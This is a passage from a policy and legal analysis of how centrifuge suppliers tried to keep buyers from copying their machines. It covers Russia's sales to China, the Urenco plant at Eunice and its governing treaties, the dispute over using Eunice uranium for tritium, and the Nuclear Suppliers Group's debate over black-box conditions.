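As Aladko summarises the 1992 agreement, China may not use the equipment, materials or know-how it receives for nuclear explosives or "for any other military purpose". The Treaty of Washington has no such phrase. The 1992 agreement also requires China to keep everything it receives on its own territory unless Russia consents in writing to a transfer.

Russia also obtained the right to oversee how China uses what it supplied, as long as this does not interfere with building or running the plant. An agreement of July 1993 provides for regular visits by Russian specialists. The European governments have no such right over the plant in New Mexico.

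The agreement did much less to prevent copying. According to the Rosatom official, it contained no provisions that would have prevented a transfer of intellectual property, and it even anticipated a transfer of technology, although none took place. Aladko's reading of the text partly supports this. One paragraph allows the two sides to consider a sale of the technology later, but others require China to protect confidential data and to get Russia's written consent before sharing them with a third party. None of the 1992 clauses Aladko describes would have stopped CNNC from studying a Russian centrifuge and building its own version for a civilian plant in China. A general nuclear cooperation agreement of April 1996 set terms for reproducing transferred items, so Russia may have had some legal basis for objecting before 2007. The Rosatom official, however, did not describe Russia's legal position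 that way.

Russia closed the gap with a protocol in November 2007, before it sold the fourth phase. The protocol forbids China to reproduce or export Russian centrifuge plants, their components or the know-how behind them without permission. Aladko, citing a Russian book from 2011, considers the worry about copying well founded because China had already tried to copy the sixth-generation machines.

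The ban came late, because CNNC had produced its first centrifuge in 2002 and started work on a plant for its own machines in June 2007, five months before the governments signed the protocol. The new terms could still protect the seventh- and eighth-generation machines of phase IV, which Russia began to deliver in 2009.

The protocol also requires China to dispose of centrifuges that no longer work, and lets Russia monitor the disposal. A broken machine is probably the easiest one to take apart, because it does not have to go back into service. Phase I had been running for ten years when the protocol introduced this rule, so it did not cover the earliest failures, but it probably covered most of the machines. Russia designed its sixth-generation centrifuges to last 15 years and expected them to run for 30, so the phase I machines would retire between 2012 and 2027. The obligations also continue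 after the agreement ends for dealings that began under it.

### Who built the plants and who ran them

Yevgeny Adamov, Mikhailov's successor as minister, visited Beijing in June 1998 and offered to build as many enrichment plants as the Chinese wanted. He added that Russia was not supplying its most advanced technology. Nuclear Engineering International, which reported the visit, described the project as a turnkey plant (one the supplier hands over ready to run) with no transfer of technology.

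CNNC experts gave Zhang a different account, in which the Russians supplied the centrifuges and technical help, while the Chinese built the plants and operate them. Both accounts could be true if Chinese builders put up the halls and Russian specialists directed the work on the process equipment. Neither makes clear who mounted the centrifuges and connected the pipes, which matters for secrecy because installers handle every centrifuge.

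Chinese operators ran the plants. Russia started a pilot cascade in November 1994 to train Chinese workers, more than two years before phase I opened, and it trained Chinese specialists in Russia for phase IV. The operators then had years to see how the machines ran and failed.

Bukharin reports that Russia shrouded certain sensitive equipment, but not the centrifuges. A centrifuge's casing hides its rotor, so a visitor to the hall would still learn little about the rotor. A shroud or seal would have mattered more against someone with time to open a centrifuge.

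Russia therefore achieved the four parts of black-box supply to different degrees. It had strong promises from China on weapons and retransfer, and it withheld design and manufacturing technology, at least formally. Its control over installation and repair seems to have been weaker than "turnkey" implies.

### The safeguards agreement between Russia, China and the IAEA

China is a recognised nuclear-weapon state, so, like the United States, it decides which civilian sites to offer for IAEA inspection. It offered the first three Russian-supplied plants, but the IAEA chose only the two phases at Hanzhong. Zhang's Chinese contacts and Bukharin both say the agency left out Lanzhou because it was short of money.

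Russia, China and the IAEA developed the inspection method together in the Tripartite Enrichment Project. Aladko notes that they intended the method for any plant with Russian centrifuges, so the project also gave the IAEA a chance to develop methods for future plants in countries without nuclear weapons.

The Russian design made inspection difficult. Operators can rearrange the cascades by turning valves, and the flexible pipework lets them route gas around inspectors' instruments. The inspection method therefore had to detect production of highly enriched uranium, production of more low-enriched uranium than the operator had declared, and removal of uranium from the plant.

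Outside the cascade hall, inspectors would check the records, account for the uranium in the cylinders and compare shipments with receipts. They would take swipe samples, wiping surfaces for particles whose enrichment a laboratory can measure. Inside the hall, they would look over the equipment, take more swipes and collect particles on filters. Instruments would continuously measure the product's flow and enrichment. Seals and cameras would cover the entrances and the stations where operators turn solid uranium hexafluoride into gas and back.

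As of 2001 the IAEA lacked the funds to design the flow and enrichment monitor planned for the product and waste pipes. This was a serious omission because the plant's operators could easily redirect the gas, but the consequences were limited, since China could make uranium for weapons elsewhere if it wanted to.

The project is a useful precedent for supplier control because Russia, as the supplier state, took part in designing the inspections. That presumably helped it limit what inspectors would learn about its machines. Zhang's table marks only phases I and II as under safeguards, not any of the plants that China equipped itself.

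### How Zhang estimated China's own capacity

China does not publish figures for most of its plants. Zhang based the 2015 estimates on Chinese publications (including the nuclear safety regulator's annual reports), commercial satellite images, and exchanges with Chinese nuclear experts. Zhang identified ten operating enrichment facilities at four sites.

CNNC's research institute in Tianjin produced the first Chinese centrifuge of the new programme in 2002, and development sped up after China committed in 2004 to expanding nuclear power rapidly. In June 2007, CNNC began building a demonstration plant of 0.5 million SWU a year at Lanzhou, next to the Russian-supplied one, and it started operating on 12 July 2010. A second domestic plant followed at Lanzhou in December 2012, another at Emeishan in Sichuan in about 2013, and a larger one at Hanzhong in about 2014.

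World Nuclear News' *China builds uranium enrichment centrifuge* reports a CNNC statement from early 2013 that the company had installed its first domestically produced centrifuge at Lanzhou. This seems to date the breakthrough later than 2010, when China's demonstration plant was built, by Zhang's account. The statement most likely refers to the next plant, which Zhang treats as the start of commercial use.

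Zhang estimated that by 2015 China's civilian centrifuge plants could produce 4.5 million SWU a year, 1.5 million from Russian machines and 3 million from Chinese ones. Another 2 million SWU of annual capacity was under construction, all of it using Chinese machines. The World Nuclear Association, an industry body, had estimated the total for 2014 at only 2.2 million, with 0.7 million from Chinese machines.

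CNNC experts also told Zhang that their centrifuges outperform the Russian ones of the first three phases. Zhang tested this by comparing the plants' annual output per square metre of floor space. The first three Russian plants deliver about 20 SWU, and the Chinese plants average about 28, or 40 per cent more. If the Chinese plants stack their centrifuges to the same height as the Russian plants, each Chinese centrifuge produces about 3.5 SWU a year. Zhang concludes that the Chinese centrifuge may be approaching Russia's eighth generation, although 3.5 SWU is closer to the output of the seventh.

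This comparison is weaker than it looks. Only the demonstration plant had a capacity that someone else had reported, 0.5 million SWU in 18,750 square metres, or 27 SWU per square metre. Zhang estimated the others mostly from roof area, then checked the results with Chinese experts. The average of 28 therefore largely repeats the demonstration plant's figure. That figure also depends on how the centrifuges are stacked. Copies of the sixth-generation centrifuge that were no better than the originals would also deliver about 27 SWU per square metre if they were stacked four levels high instead of the three Zhang assumes.

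Lewis studied similar images in 2013 and estimated 13 to 14 SWU per square metre, half of Zhang's figure. He concluded that China was still some way behind Russia. Much of the disagreement appears to come from how the two counted the halls at Lanzhou. Lewis divided 0.5 million SWU over two halls with a combined floor area of 39,000 square metres. Zhang treats two halls of nearly that combined size as separate plants, each with a capacity of 0.5 million SWU.

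Lewis and Zhang disagree even more about the domestic plant at Hanzhong, where Lewis estimated 0.25 million SWU and Zhang 1.2 million. Chinese experts had told Zhang that the columns there are twice as high because the site is short of land. Lewis had counted half as many cooling fans at Hanzhong as at Lanzhou, which is hard to reconcile with the higher estimate, but the building was still unfinished in his image. Satellite images don't show how high the machines are stacked, so outsiders cannot determine the plant's capacity from them alone.

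China was independent whichever answer is correct. Even if Lewis is right about Hanzhong and Zhang is right about the other plants, domestic machines supplied more than half of China's capacity in 2015. If a Chinese centrifuge delivers 3.5 SWU a year, Zhang's figure of 3 million SWU would require about 860,000 of them. Either way, CNNC had learned to make centrifuges in very large numbers.

### The plants of 2018 and 2023

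In March 2018 CNNC announced that it had completed a large demonstration project at Hanzhong with a new generation of centrifuges. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *China adds new enrichment facility at the Hanzhong plant*, the company said it had developed them itself, with its own intellectual property. Zhang calls these the second Chinese generation and dates their first operation to 2017.

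Two much larger plants with second-generation machines followed in 2023. Zhang's *China started operation of two new enrichment plants in 2023* reports that the Emeishan plant began trial production in January and the Lanzhou plant in the autumn. Each has an estimated capacity of 1.5 to 2 million SWU a year, so either may exceed all the capacity Russia supplied over two decades.

Zhang estimated China's total enrichment capacity in December 2023 at about 11 million SWU a year, roughly what 70 gigawatts of reactors need. Russian machines provide about a seventh of this, down from a third in 2015. Zhang expected China to need about 13 million SWU a year by 2030 and to add at least 2 million SWU a year of capacity between 2026 and 2030.

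Russia kept its access to the Chinese market at first. Alongside phase IV, it agreed to supply up to 1 million SWU a year of enriched uranium or enrichment services for eleven years from 2010. It has also kept developing its centrifuges, and Aladko reports that it now operates a supercritical ninth generation and is testing a tenth. But she also cites forecasts that by 2030 Russia's share of world enrichment capacity will fall from almost half to 36 per cent, while China's rises from 10 to 25 per cent. Bukharin had warned of this long-term damage in 2004.

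### Where the Chinese design came from

Three sources could have contributed to the Chinese centrifuge: the Russian machines, China's own research, and the Urenco designs that A. Q. Khan took from the Netherlands.

Chinese centrifuge research began in 1958 and became a serious effort in the mid-1970s, involving CNNC's Tianjin institute, the Hanzhong plant and Tsinghua University. Lewis reports that by 1981 China had a supercritical centrifuge made of maraging steel, a very strong alloy, and that it had drawn on material published abroad. China apparently produced a little enriched uranium before it reorganised the programme between 1983 and 1986. The pilot plant at Hanzhong followed in the mid-1980s and also seems to have used supercritical machines. After more than thirty years of work, China therefore had a centrifuge that could enrich uranium, but not one it wanted to install in the hundreds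 of thousands.

Khan claimed to have set up a centrifuge plant near Hanzhong before 1985. Lewis is noncommittal about whether he did, and suggests the Chinese may have been unimpressed with what he brought. Zhang could not establish whether Khan contributed significantly to the pilot plant. Even if he did, China later abandoned that project in favour of Russian machines, so his designs seem unlikely to be the main source of China's later centrifuges.

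The evidence that the Chinese design came from the Russian machines is stronger, though circumstantial. Zhang writes that the Chinese technology is "likely based on the Russian technology" and that CNNC began to localise it as the imports arrived. The timing is consistent with this, as the first Chinese centrifuge appeared five years after phase I opened. The design may be too. Industry sources quoted by the International Panel on Fissile Materials described the centrifuges in the first domestic plant as small and less advanced than the latest Russian and Urenco models. If that is right, Chinese engineers tried supercritical machines in the 1980s, then turned to something closer to the short Russian type after seeing it work.

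They may also have had help from people in Russia. Bukharin reports that in 2000 the Russian security service caught a Chinese citizen in the Urals buying centrifuge documents and equipment from enrichment workers. Nobody has shown publicly that this material reached CNNC or that the buyer worked for it. The incident resembles the Khan affair. If documents from other sales reached CNNC, some of what looks like reverse engineering may have been theft.

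China most plausibly developed its own centrifuges by combining Russian machines with Chinese expertise. The imports exposed CNNC to a working design and years of operating data, and its own research had trained people who could understand both. Libya also received complete centrifuges but could do little with them without such people. China took eight years to go from a first centrifuge in 2002 to a working plant in 2010, which is as long as the NRC estimates experienced makers need for a new series. This suggests that the engineers still had to work out a great deal for themselves.

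CNNC's description of its machines as independently developed does not rule out that it studied Russian centrifuges first. There is no agreed point at which a design made that way stops being a copy. To judge how close the Chinese machines are to the Russian ones, an outsider would need their dimensions, materials and bearing designs, which are not in the open literature. There is also no reliable account there of whether Chinese engineers took a Russian centrifuge apart.

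### How much protection the Russian terms gave

Black-box supply did not prevent China from learning to build centrifuges, and it probably did not prevent China from copying the Russian ones. Thirteen years passed between the opening of phase I and the first domestic plant, but the terms of sale do not explain the whole delay, because China had little reason to hurry for much of that time. The first three phases covered the demand of all the reactors it had planned in the 1990s, and CNNC stepped up its own programme only when the government decided to build many more reactors.

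The sale most likely sped up the Chinese programme overall, because without it China would have had to rescue its pilot project or start again, and would probably have taken longer. Withholding the manufacturing technology reduced this effect by an amount that nobody can now measure, since China would almost certainly have had its own machines sooner if Russia had sold it the drawings and a centrifuge factory.

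Russia never tried the strictest version of black-box supply. The original agreement did not explicitly ban copying, the disposal of broken machines was not monitored for the first ten years, and China did much of the building. A supplier that kept all installation and repair work for its own staff, and counted broken machines from the first day, might have protected its technology for longer, although China would still have had its researchers, a large industry and a strong motive.

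Copying also weakened the promises attached to the Russian plants. The 1992 ban on military use covers the know-how that China received as well as the equipment, so Russia could argue that it extends to Chinese centrifuges derived from Russian ones. Zhang identifies a smaller building near Emeishan, probably in operation before 2009, as a possible centrifuge plant for military or dual use. To invoke the ban there, Russia would have to show that the building contains centrifuges and that their design derives from Russian ones. Russian specialists have a right to visit the plants that Russia equipped, but no published agreement gives them access to this building.

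## ETC centrifuges in New Mexico, from 2003

In New Mexico, the supplier runs the plant itself, whereas a state company, CNNC, ran the centrifuge plants that Russia supplied to China. The 1992 treaty provided for a joint venture between Urenco and American firms. But *Department of Energy* (2014), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, states that by 2014 the operator, Louisiana Energy Services, was a Urenco subsidiary. Americans work at the plant and American regulators oversee it, but no American company has the access to its machines that CNNC had to Russia's. A separate company, ETC, keeps the design and manufacturing knowledge, so even Urenco's staff are supposed to run centrifuges without knowing how to build them.

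### The plant at Eunice

Louisiana Energy Services first planned to build a uranium enrichment plant near Homer, Louisiana. An NRC licensing board refused a licence in 1997, after residents of two nearby Black communities challenged the choice of site, and the company withdrew its application the following year. In December 2003 it applied to build outside Eunice, New Mexico. The NRC granted that licence in 2006, and the plant opened in 2010.

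Urenco gave the plant's capacity in 2021 as 4.6 million SWU a year, about a quarter of the company's total. At 40 to 100 SWU a year per machine, that would take 46,000 to 115,000 centrifuges. In July 2023 Urenco approved an expansion of 700,000 SWU a year, which would bring the plant to about 5.3 million. According to the notices collected in WISE Uranium Project's *Urenco USA uranium enrichment plant (USA)*, the first new cascade began production in May 2025 and the NRC cleared a second that September. A later expansion that Nuclear News reported in 2026 would add another 2.1 million SWU.

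The plant is also enriching uranium further than before. In December 2024 the NRC raised the licensed limit from 5.5 per cent uranium-235 to just under 10 per cent, and a year later the plant finished its first run at 8.5 per cent. Urenco told the NRC in 2023 that it also intended to seek a licence for up to 20 per cent, in a new building. The 1992 treaty sets no limit on enrichment, so the American licence sets the binding limit at Eunice.

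### How the Treaty of Cardiff separated makers from operators

ETC took its present form because Areva, the French nuclear company, wanted Urenco's centrifuges to replace its old gaseous diffusion plant but would still compete with Urenco for customers. The two companies agreed to own ETC equally and to concentrate centrifuge research and manufacturing there. Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and France set the conditions in the Treaty of Cardiff, which they signed on 12 July 2005 and which took effect a year later. The text is in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement regarding Collaboration in Centrifuge Technology* (2007).

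Article VII bars ETC's shareholders from seeing classified information "by reason of such shareholding", so Urenco's half-ownership of ETC gives it no right to ETC's drawings. As an operator, Urenco can still receive the information it needs to run a plant safely, but nothing beyond that, according to *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?* (Hibbs and Rengifo, 2013). As in the 1992 treaty, secrets built into equipment count as classified, so buying a centrifuge does not entitle an operator to study its insides.

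Other clauses direct new centrifuge knowledge to ETC. The governments may support commercial centrifuge research elsewhere only if ETC has first been offered the project and declined it, and they must hold Urenco and Areva to the same rule. The French Assemblée nationale describes this as a right of first refusal. The governments also promise to help ETC obtain any centrifuge technology that arises in plants using its machines. ETC thus learns of any better way operators find to run a cascade, and passes its own improvements to them inside finished machines.

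According to Hibbs and Rengifo, the European Commission, which enforces competition law, also barred shareholders from giving ETC's managers commercial data. Without this rule, Urenco and Areva might have learned each other's plans through the company they both owned.

A Quadripartite Committee supervises the arrangement. Each of the four governments has one vote, and all decisions must be unanimous. The committee decides on transfers of ETC's technology outside the four countries, approves the sites of ETC's factories and any change in who controls the company, and rules on questions of secrecy. ETC must carry out the committee's directives.

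France thereby gained a veto over exports, but its power to block supplies to Eunice is limited because Article II forbids the four governments to take any action under the Treaty of Cardiff that would impede the 1992 treaty with the United States. The three Almelo governments still have their older veto in the Joint Committee. The four partners agreed to submit disputes among themselves to binding arbitration unless one of them objects on security grounds. The 1992 treaty has no similar provision for disputes with the United States.

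The separation of ownership from knowledge became important in 2013, when all of Urenco's owners (the British and Dutch governments and two German utilities) were preparing to sell. Press reports named possible buyers as far away as Japan and Singapore. The Dutch government wanted the Almelo states to have powers to approve shareholders, take away their votes and dismiss directors who created a proliferation risk. The other sellers and some potential buyers replied that such terms would deter buyers.

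Hibbs and Rengifo thought a sale was unlikely to spread the technology, because governments, not shareholders, control access to it. They acknowledged that new owners might press the Joint Committee to loosen its oversight, but thought the committee was unlikely to agree. The sale never went ahead, so these predictions were not tested.

### Who works on the machines

Hibbs and Rengifo describe all the plants with ETC centrifuges, in Europe and the United States, as black boxes "in principle". In practice they found a few "gray" areas, where ETC had shared limited pieces of classified information with nuclear regulators, who had to satisfy themselves that the plants were safe, and with the people building centrifuges for the plants. In the United States, a small number of people at the NRC and at Urenco's subsidiary had received some design information.

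The second group matters more for copying the centrifuge, because an assembler handles the parts before anyone closes the casing, while a regulator reads about the parts that affect safety. Some of the people with design information work for Urenco's American subsidiary, so at least part of the assembly probably takes place at Eunice. If the rotors arrive finished, assemblers there would not learn how ETC forms and treats them.

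Hibbs and Rengifo do not say who employs the assemblers, or who installs and repairs the machines, and the treaties give only a partial answer. Under the 1992 Annex, Urenco staff are expected to provide technical support on site. Under the 2011 treaty for later American plants, ETC staff are expected to provide it, or staff of the operating companies where appropriate. Most likely, ETC's people, or people ETC has chosen and the authorities have cleared, do any work that exposes the inside of a centrifuge, and the subsidiary's staff run the cascades.

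Operators should seldom need to open a machine for repair, since they usually leave failed centrifuges in place. In July 2024, after a magnitude 5.0 earthquake in Texas, the plant's operator took three centrifuges out of service and found no leaks. The 2011 treaty does address what someone could learn from a broken machine, by requiring the guide to data already known to the suppliers to cover "information contained in failed centrifuges". That would help ETC examine a machine that had failed in the United States without American officials treating its findings as a new American secret.

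McGoldrick, who had negotiated nuclear agreements for the State Department, wrote in *Limiting Transfers of Enrichment and Reprocessing Technology* (2011) that the Urenco technology at Eunice is "black-boxed" and that no sensitive nuclear technology or Restricted Data goes to the United States. But Article II of the 1992 treaty permits the transfer of centrifuge technology, including know-how, and Article III covers technology "transferred into the United States".

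Most of this conflict comes from two meanings of "technology". Under the treaty, even a closed centrifuge is technology, whereas McGoldrick means knowledge the recipient could use. The treaty also sets out what Urenco may transfer, while McGoldrick describes what the company chose to transfer. Most of the Restricted Data would be generated at the plant, so the usual worry is that it will leave the United States.

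Part of the conflict remains because the 1992 treaty has detailed rules for sending secret papers to the NRC, and Hibbs and Rengifo report that some Americans received design information. McGoldrick's "no" should therefore be "very little". McGoldrick also says that Russia supplied China under black-box conditions, although Russia's terms were much looser, so readers cannot tell from the label alone who may open a machine.

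Nobody has publicly reported an attempt to copy the centrifuges at Eunice. This is only weak evidence that the black-box terms work, because the United States had little reason to try. The American company USEC had spent $2.5 billion on its own centrifuge by 2014, according to GAO. The US government valued that machine partly because promises to foreign suppliers did not restrict its use. USEC told GAO that all the centrifuge's components were American or free of such restrictions. If USEC's engineers had borrowed from ETC's design, the European governments could have argued that their restrictions applied to the American machine too.

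### The Treaty of Paris and Areva's American plant

Areva also wanted an American plant, Eagle Rock, near Idaho Falls, Idaho. The 1992 treaty covered only a single Urenco plant, and France was not a party to it, so the United States and the four Cardiff governments signed the Treaty of Paris on 24 February 2011. It entered into force on 31 January 2012. The text is in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement regarding the Establishment, Construction and Operation of Uranium Enrichment Installations* (2012).

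The new treaty's definitions reflect ETC's separation from the operators. "ETC Centrifuge Technology" is technology that ETC owns, holds or develops, or that its licensees develop and license back to it. "Operations Technology" belongs to the operators and comes from building and running plants. Both may enter the United States, and the promise of peaceful use covers both. Technology from Britain, Germany or the Netherlands may go back only to those three countries, and technology from France only to France.

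The treaty also had to stop American data from passing between the two competitors through ETC. Suppose Eagle Rock produced a secret figure on how centrifuges fail that Urenco already knew from its own plants but Areva did not. ETC could receive the figure but would have to keep it from French nationals, including those it employed. If Areva knew the figure and Urenco did not, ETC would have to keep it from British, German and Dutch nationals.

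The Europeans may share the plant's Restricted Data among themselves under the agreed procedure, but the United States gained the right to require its written consent before they pass the data to any other country. The United States can also send the plant's uranium to more countries than before. The 1992 treaty came with a list of approved countries. The agreed minute in Tractatenblad's *Overeenkomst betreffende installaties voor de verrijking van uranium* (2011) allows exports to any country that has a nuclear cooperation agreement in force with the United States. Exports to states without nuclear weapons must also follow the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines.

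Areva received an NRC licence for Eagle Rock in October 2011 but never built the plant. Its successor, Orano, has since chosen Oak Ridge, Tennessee, as the site for an enrichment plant. The Treaty of Paris extends to Areva's legal successors, so an Oak Ridge plant with ETC centrifuges would not need a new treaty.

### May Eunice's uranium help to make tritium for warheads?

The most serious known dispute over the suppliers' rights in the United States has been about weapons rather than copying. American warheads contain tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that increases their explosive power. About 5.5 per cent of it decays each year, so the Department of Energy has to keep producing more, which it does with the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a government-owned power company.

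TVA places rods containing lithium in its Watts Bar 1 reactor, instead of the boron rods that ordinary reactors use. Neutrons from the uranium fuel turn some of the lithium into tritium. After about 18 months TVA removes the rods and sends them to a government site in South Carolina, which extracts the tritium. The reactor generates electricity for the public throughout.

Urenco's subsidiary agreed in 2006 and 2010 to supply TVA with enriched uranium. The United States had promised to use the centrifuges only for "peaceful, non-explosive purposes", but they would help maintain its nuclear weapons if TVA loaded that uranium into Watts Bar 1.

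Article III of the 1992 treaty applies the promise to "special nuclear material" made with the transferred technology and to any special nuclear material made from that material. The treaty's definition of the term includes enriched uranium and plutonium but not tritium.

In the Congressional Research Service memo of May 2012, Garvey set out two readings of the promise and did not choose between them. On the broad reading, the uranium may "only" be used peacefully, so TVA cannot use it to make a weapons ingredient, whatever that ingredient's legal category and however much electricity the reactor also produces. On the narrow reading, the second clause shows that the drafters meant to control only uranium and the plutonium made from it.

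Garvey gives two objections to the broad reading. The first is that it would make the second clause redundant, since a ban on all non-peaceful uses of the uranium would already rule out making plutonium for bombs. But the second clause has a purpose even on the broad reading, because it covers plutonium made during a peaceful use of the uranium. Every uranium-fuelled power reactor makes some plutonium while generating electricity, and a government might decide years later to extract it for weapons.

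The harder objection to a broad reading is that, if every indirect military benefit counts, a power station running on Urenco's uranium could not supply electricity to a military base. The agreement between the United States and Euratom expressly allows this in a minute, but the 1992 treaty has no such exception. A sensible broad reading would have to distinguish between a reactor that feeds the general grid and one that TVA has deliberately loaded with rods for the weapons programme. That distinction is reasonable, but the treaty does not state it.

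### Where the governments stood

The Department of Energy has consistently held that it may not use Urenco's uranium to produce tritium. It requires "unobligated" fuel, meaning that no promise to another country restricts the uranium, or the technology used to process it, to peaceful use. The department's 1999 agreement with TVA requires such fuel in any reactor core that produces tritium.

The department's legal explanation was not always sound. An official at its nuclear weapons agency told the Congressional Research Service in 2011 that the restrictions followed partly from the Euratom agreement, which bans use for "any military purpose". Garvey doubted that the agreement covered centrifuges, because it defines equipment as complete reactors and any other items the parties agree to add. The State Department later told GAO that the parties had never added enrichment technology. The case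 against using Urenco's uranium therefore rests on the 1992 treaty and on policy.

GAO also concluded that the 1992 treaty allows both readings. It contrasted the treaty's wording with that of the 1999 agreement on Australian laser enrichment, which expressly includes by-products such as tritium. President Clinton acknowledged in his message to Congress at the time that the United States could not make tritium with the Australian technology.

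State Department officials gave GAO a more practical reason for the broad reading. The United States supplies nuclear material and equipment to many countries on condition that they do not use it for weapons. If the United States made tritium with Urenco's uranium, those countries could argue that they were free to do the same with American supplies.

Urenco, the supplier company, took the opposite view. GAO describes a legal memorandum in which Urenco recounted a July 2005 meeting of the Joint Committee. At the meeting, Urenco's managers argued that TVA could use the uranium in any of its reactors without breaking the treaty. According to the memorandum, the committee confirmed that special nuclear material from the plant was for peaceful purposes only. The participants also discussed the points that TVA would use the uranium mainly for electricity and that tritium is a by-product, outside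 the definition of special nuclear material. Company officials said that the committee placed no restrictions on the contract and did not distinguish between TVA's reactors.

This is some evidence that the British, Dutch and German governments accepted the narrow reading, but it comes from a company that wanted to sell the uranium. The committee reportedly confirmed only one point, which repeats the treaty and does not settle the question. The governments could also allow the contract without approving tritium production, because TVA could burn the uranium in its other reactors. State Department officials told GAO that a private company's view carries no weight in interpreting an agreement between governments.

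The five governments could have settled the matter in the 2011 Treaty of Paris. At least some American officials knew of the problem, because Urenco's lawyers had written to the Department of Energy about it in 2008. But the treaty repeats the promise of peaceful use in almost the same words, with no mention of tritium or military purposes. Perhaps the governments thought the wording was clear enough or preferred not to reopen it.

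### The cost of the promise and the present position

Because of the American policy, the Department of Energy reimburses TVA for the extra price of unobligated fuel. The policy also affected USEC, which had installed some foreign equipment for feeding and withdrawing uranium at its planned centrifuge plant. USEC designed a way to bypass that equipment when producing for the weapons programme. According to a senior official, the foreign government whose restrictions applied to the equipment accepted this solution.

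The department can also use a cheaper method, an "obligation exchange", which swaps the legal status of one tonne of uranium with that of another tonne of the same type without moving either. The tonne that was covered by the foreign promise then counts as unobligated. The promise therefore limits how much uranium the United States can use for weapons purposes, but uranium from foreign-designed machines could still enter a tritium reactor.

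The policy became harder to sustain in May 2013, when USEC stopped enriching uranium at its last plant, in Kentucky. In 1998 government agencies had recommended unobligated fuel because they assumed the United States had plenty. By 2014 the department expected its stocks to last until the mid-2030s if one reactor made tritium, but only until the mid-2020s if two did. GAO recommended that the department reaffirm the policy or study alternatives.

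According to GAO, the agencies decided in their review to continue using unobligated uranium and called for a new American enrichment capability in time to meet military needs. World Nuclear News' *Future US enrichment needs require clarification* reports that GAO later found the department had extended its supply for at least two more decades.

The United States has thus kept to the broad reading for years without inspections to enforce it, and apparently without pressure from the suppliers. This suggests that a promise between governments can restrain even a nuclear-armed recipient when that recipient depends on similar promises from others. It does not show that the suppliers could enforce the promise if the United States changed its mind. They would then have to decide whether they agreed with the narrow reading, which Urenco says their committee let pass in 2005.

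## The Nuclear Suppliers Group makes black-box supply a common rule, 2004–2013

The European governments and Russia each worked out quite different terms for supplying centrifuges. In June 2011 the 46 governments of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) agreed on common terms for selling enrichment plants to states without nuclear weapons, including that the buyer should not be able to copy the plant. The negotiations had begun seven years earlier with an American proposal for a ban.

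### The rule before 2004

The NSG was formed in response to India's 1974 nuclear test, which used material from facilities that Canada and the United States had supplied for peaceful purposes. Under the group's first guidelines, published in 1978, suppliers were to "exercise restraint" in selling plants for enrichment or for reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. The guidelines did not define restraint. Piet de Klerk, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the group in 2011, said in Arms Control Today's *The NSG in a Time of Change* that many members had treated the term as a ban.

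Under the first guidelines, McGoldrick writes, a buyer also had to accept IAEA safeguards on any plant of the same type as the one supplied that it built within an agreed period. Suppliers thus assumed that a buyer might copy the plant, and wanted inspectors to have access to the copy. The group dropped this rule after 1992, when it began to require buyers without nuclear weapons to put all their nuclear activities under safeguards. Inspectors could then visit a copy anyway, but neither rule tried to prevent copying.

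### From a ban to a list of conditions

On 11 February 2004, after the exposure of A. Q. Khan's network, President George W. Bush proposed that NSG members stop selling enrichment and reprocessing technology to any state that did not already have full-scale, working plants. In return, exporters would guarantee reactor fuel at a reasonable cost to states that renounced these technologies.

The main argument for a ban was that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) lets a member leave on three months' notice. A state could lawfully buy an enrichment plant, run it under inspection for years, then withdraw and make bomb material without breaking the treaty. Secret centrifuge plants are also hard for inspectors to detect, so supporters of a ban wanted as few countries as possible to know how to build them.

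Most NSG members rejected the proposal, which would have permanently divided countries into those with enrichment and those without. A ban would not have stopped Khan. Hibbs (2011), in *New Global Rules for Sensitive Nuclear Trade*, notes that Khan's network sold technology stolen from programmes in European countries that had not exported their centrifuge know-how. Viski (2012), in *The Revised Nuclear Suppliers Group Guidelines*, considers the danger Bush described unlikely, because no member had sold an enrichment or reprocessing plant to a newcomer since the group began.

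France proposed a list of conditions instead of a ban, and a Canadian version served as the working draft for several years. The conditions would let a supplier sell to a state that complied with the NPT, accepted thorough inspection and made certain promises. The United States insisted on a ban until the spring of 2008.

### Whether the Non-Proliferation Treaty gives a right to enrich

Much of the opposition rested on Article IV of the NPT. It recognises an "inalienable right" of all parties to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes without discrimination, and commits them to facilitate the exchange of equipment, materials and information. It makes no exception for sensitive technologies. States without nuclear weapons had renounced them and agreed to inspection partly in return for these terms. Many of them argue that a state that keeps its side of the bargain is therefore entitled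 to any peaceful nuclear technology, including enrichment.

The Non-Aligned Movement, which represents many developing countries, pressed this argument at the IAEA and at the 2010 NPT review conference. South Africa made the same argument inside the NSG, where it wanted NPT membership to be the only condition of supply. The Netherlands also defended the rights of compliant states, although it hosts one of Urenco's plants and had a commercial interest in limiting competition.

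John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, told an NPT meeting in 2004 that the treaty "provides no right to such sensitive nuclear technologies". Many governments thought the United States was abandoning the treaty's bargain. The Obama administration later softened the American position, and its official Ellen Tauscher said that the attempted ban had increased demand for enrichment by making the suppliers look like a cartel. But Washington kept asking individual countries to renounce such technologies. The United Arab Emirates made a binding commitment to do so in 2009, while Jordan's nuclear chief asked why his country should give up its rights.

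Article IV provides a much stronger argument against a ban on supply than against black-box terms that limit copying. It may entitle a state to develop centrifuges, but that would not oblige Urenco to sell the state its drawings. The duty to facilitate exchange does count against the suppliers, but it does not specify what any one of them must hand over. A buyer of a working plant also receives a good deal of equipment, even if it never sees the inside of a rotor.

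### The black-box condition and Canada's objection

When the United States accepted the idea of conditions in 2008, it asked for three more. A sale must not allow the buyer to replicate the technology. Suppliers would also consider whether a sale might lead neighbouring states to want enrichment plants too, and would not sell to countries that had already promised to do without enrichment. South Korea objected to the last condition because it had made such a promise in a 1992 declaration with North Korea and wanted to keep the option of enrichment. The United States dropped that condition.

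The condition on copying was the most contentious. As Viski describes the American version, suppliers would sell only turnkey plants and, if the buyer agreed, would help to operate them. Canada objected because it wanted to be able to buy centrifuge technology, improve it and compete on the world market. Under black-box terms, an owner may not study its centrifuges, so it cannot improve them and has to buy the next model from the company it hopes to compete with. That company might also sell it older models, as Russia had done when it sold China centrifuges a generation behind its own.

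In May 2008 Canada proposed that suppliers be required only to consider black-box terms, but the United States refused. Spain and Switzerland were uneasy because, if they ever joined Urenco, they expected the same access to its technology as the existing partners had. Turkey opposed the condition outright, arguing that the group should not deny technology to a state that had kept all its non-proliferation promises.

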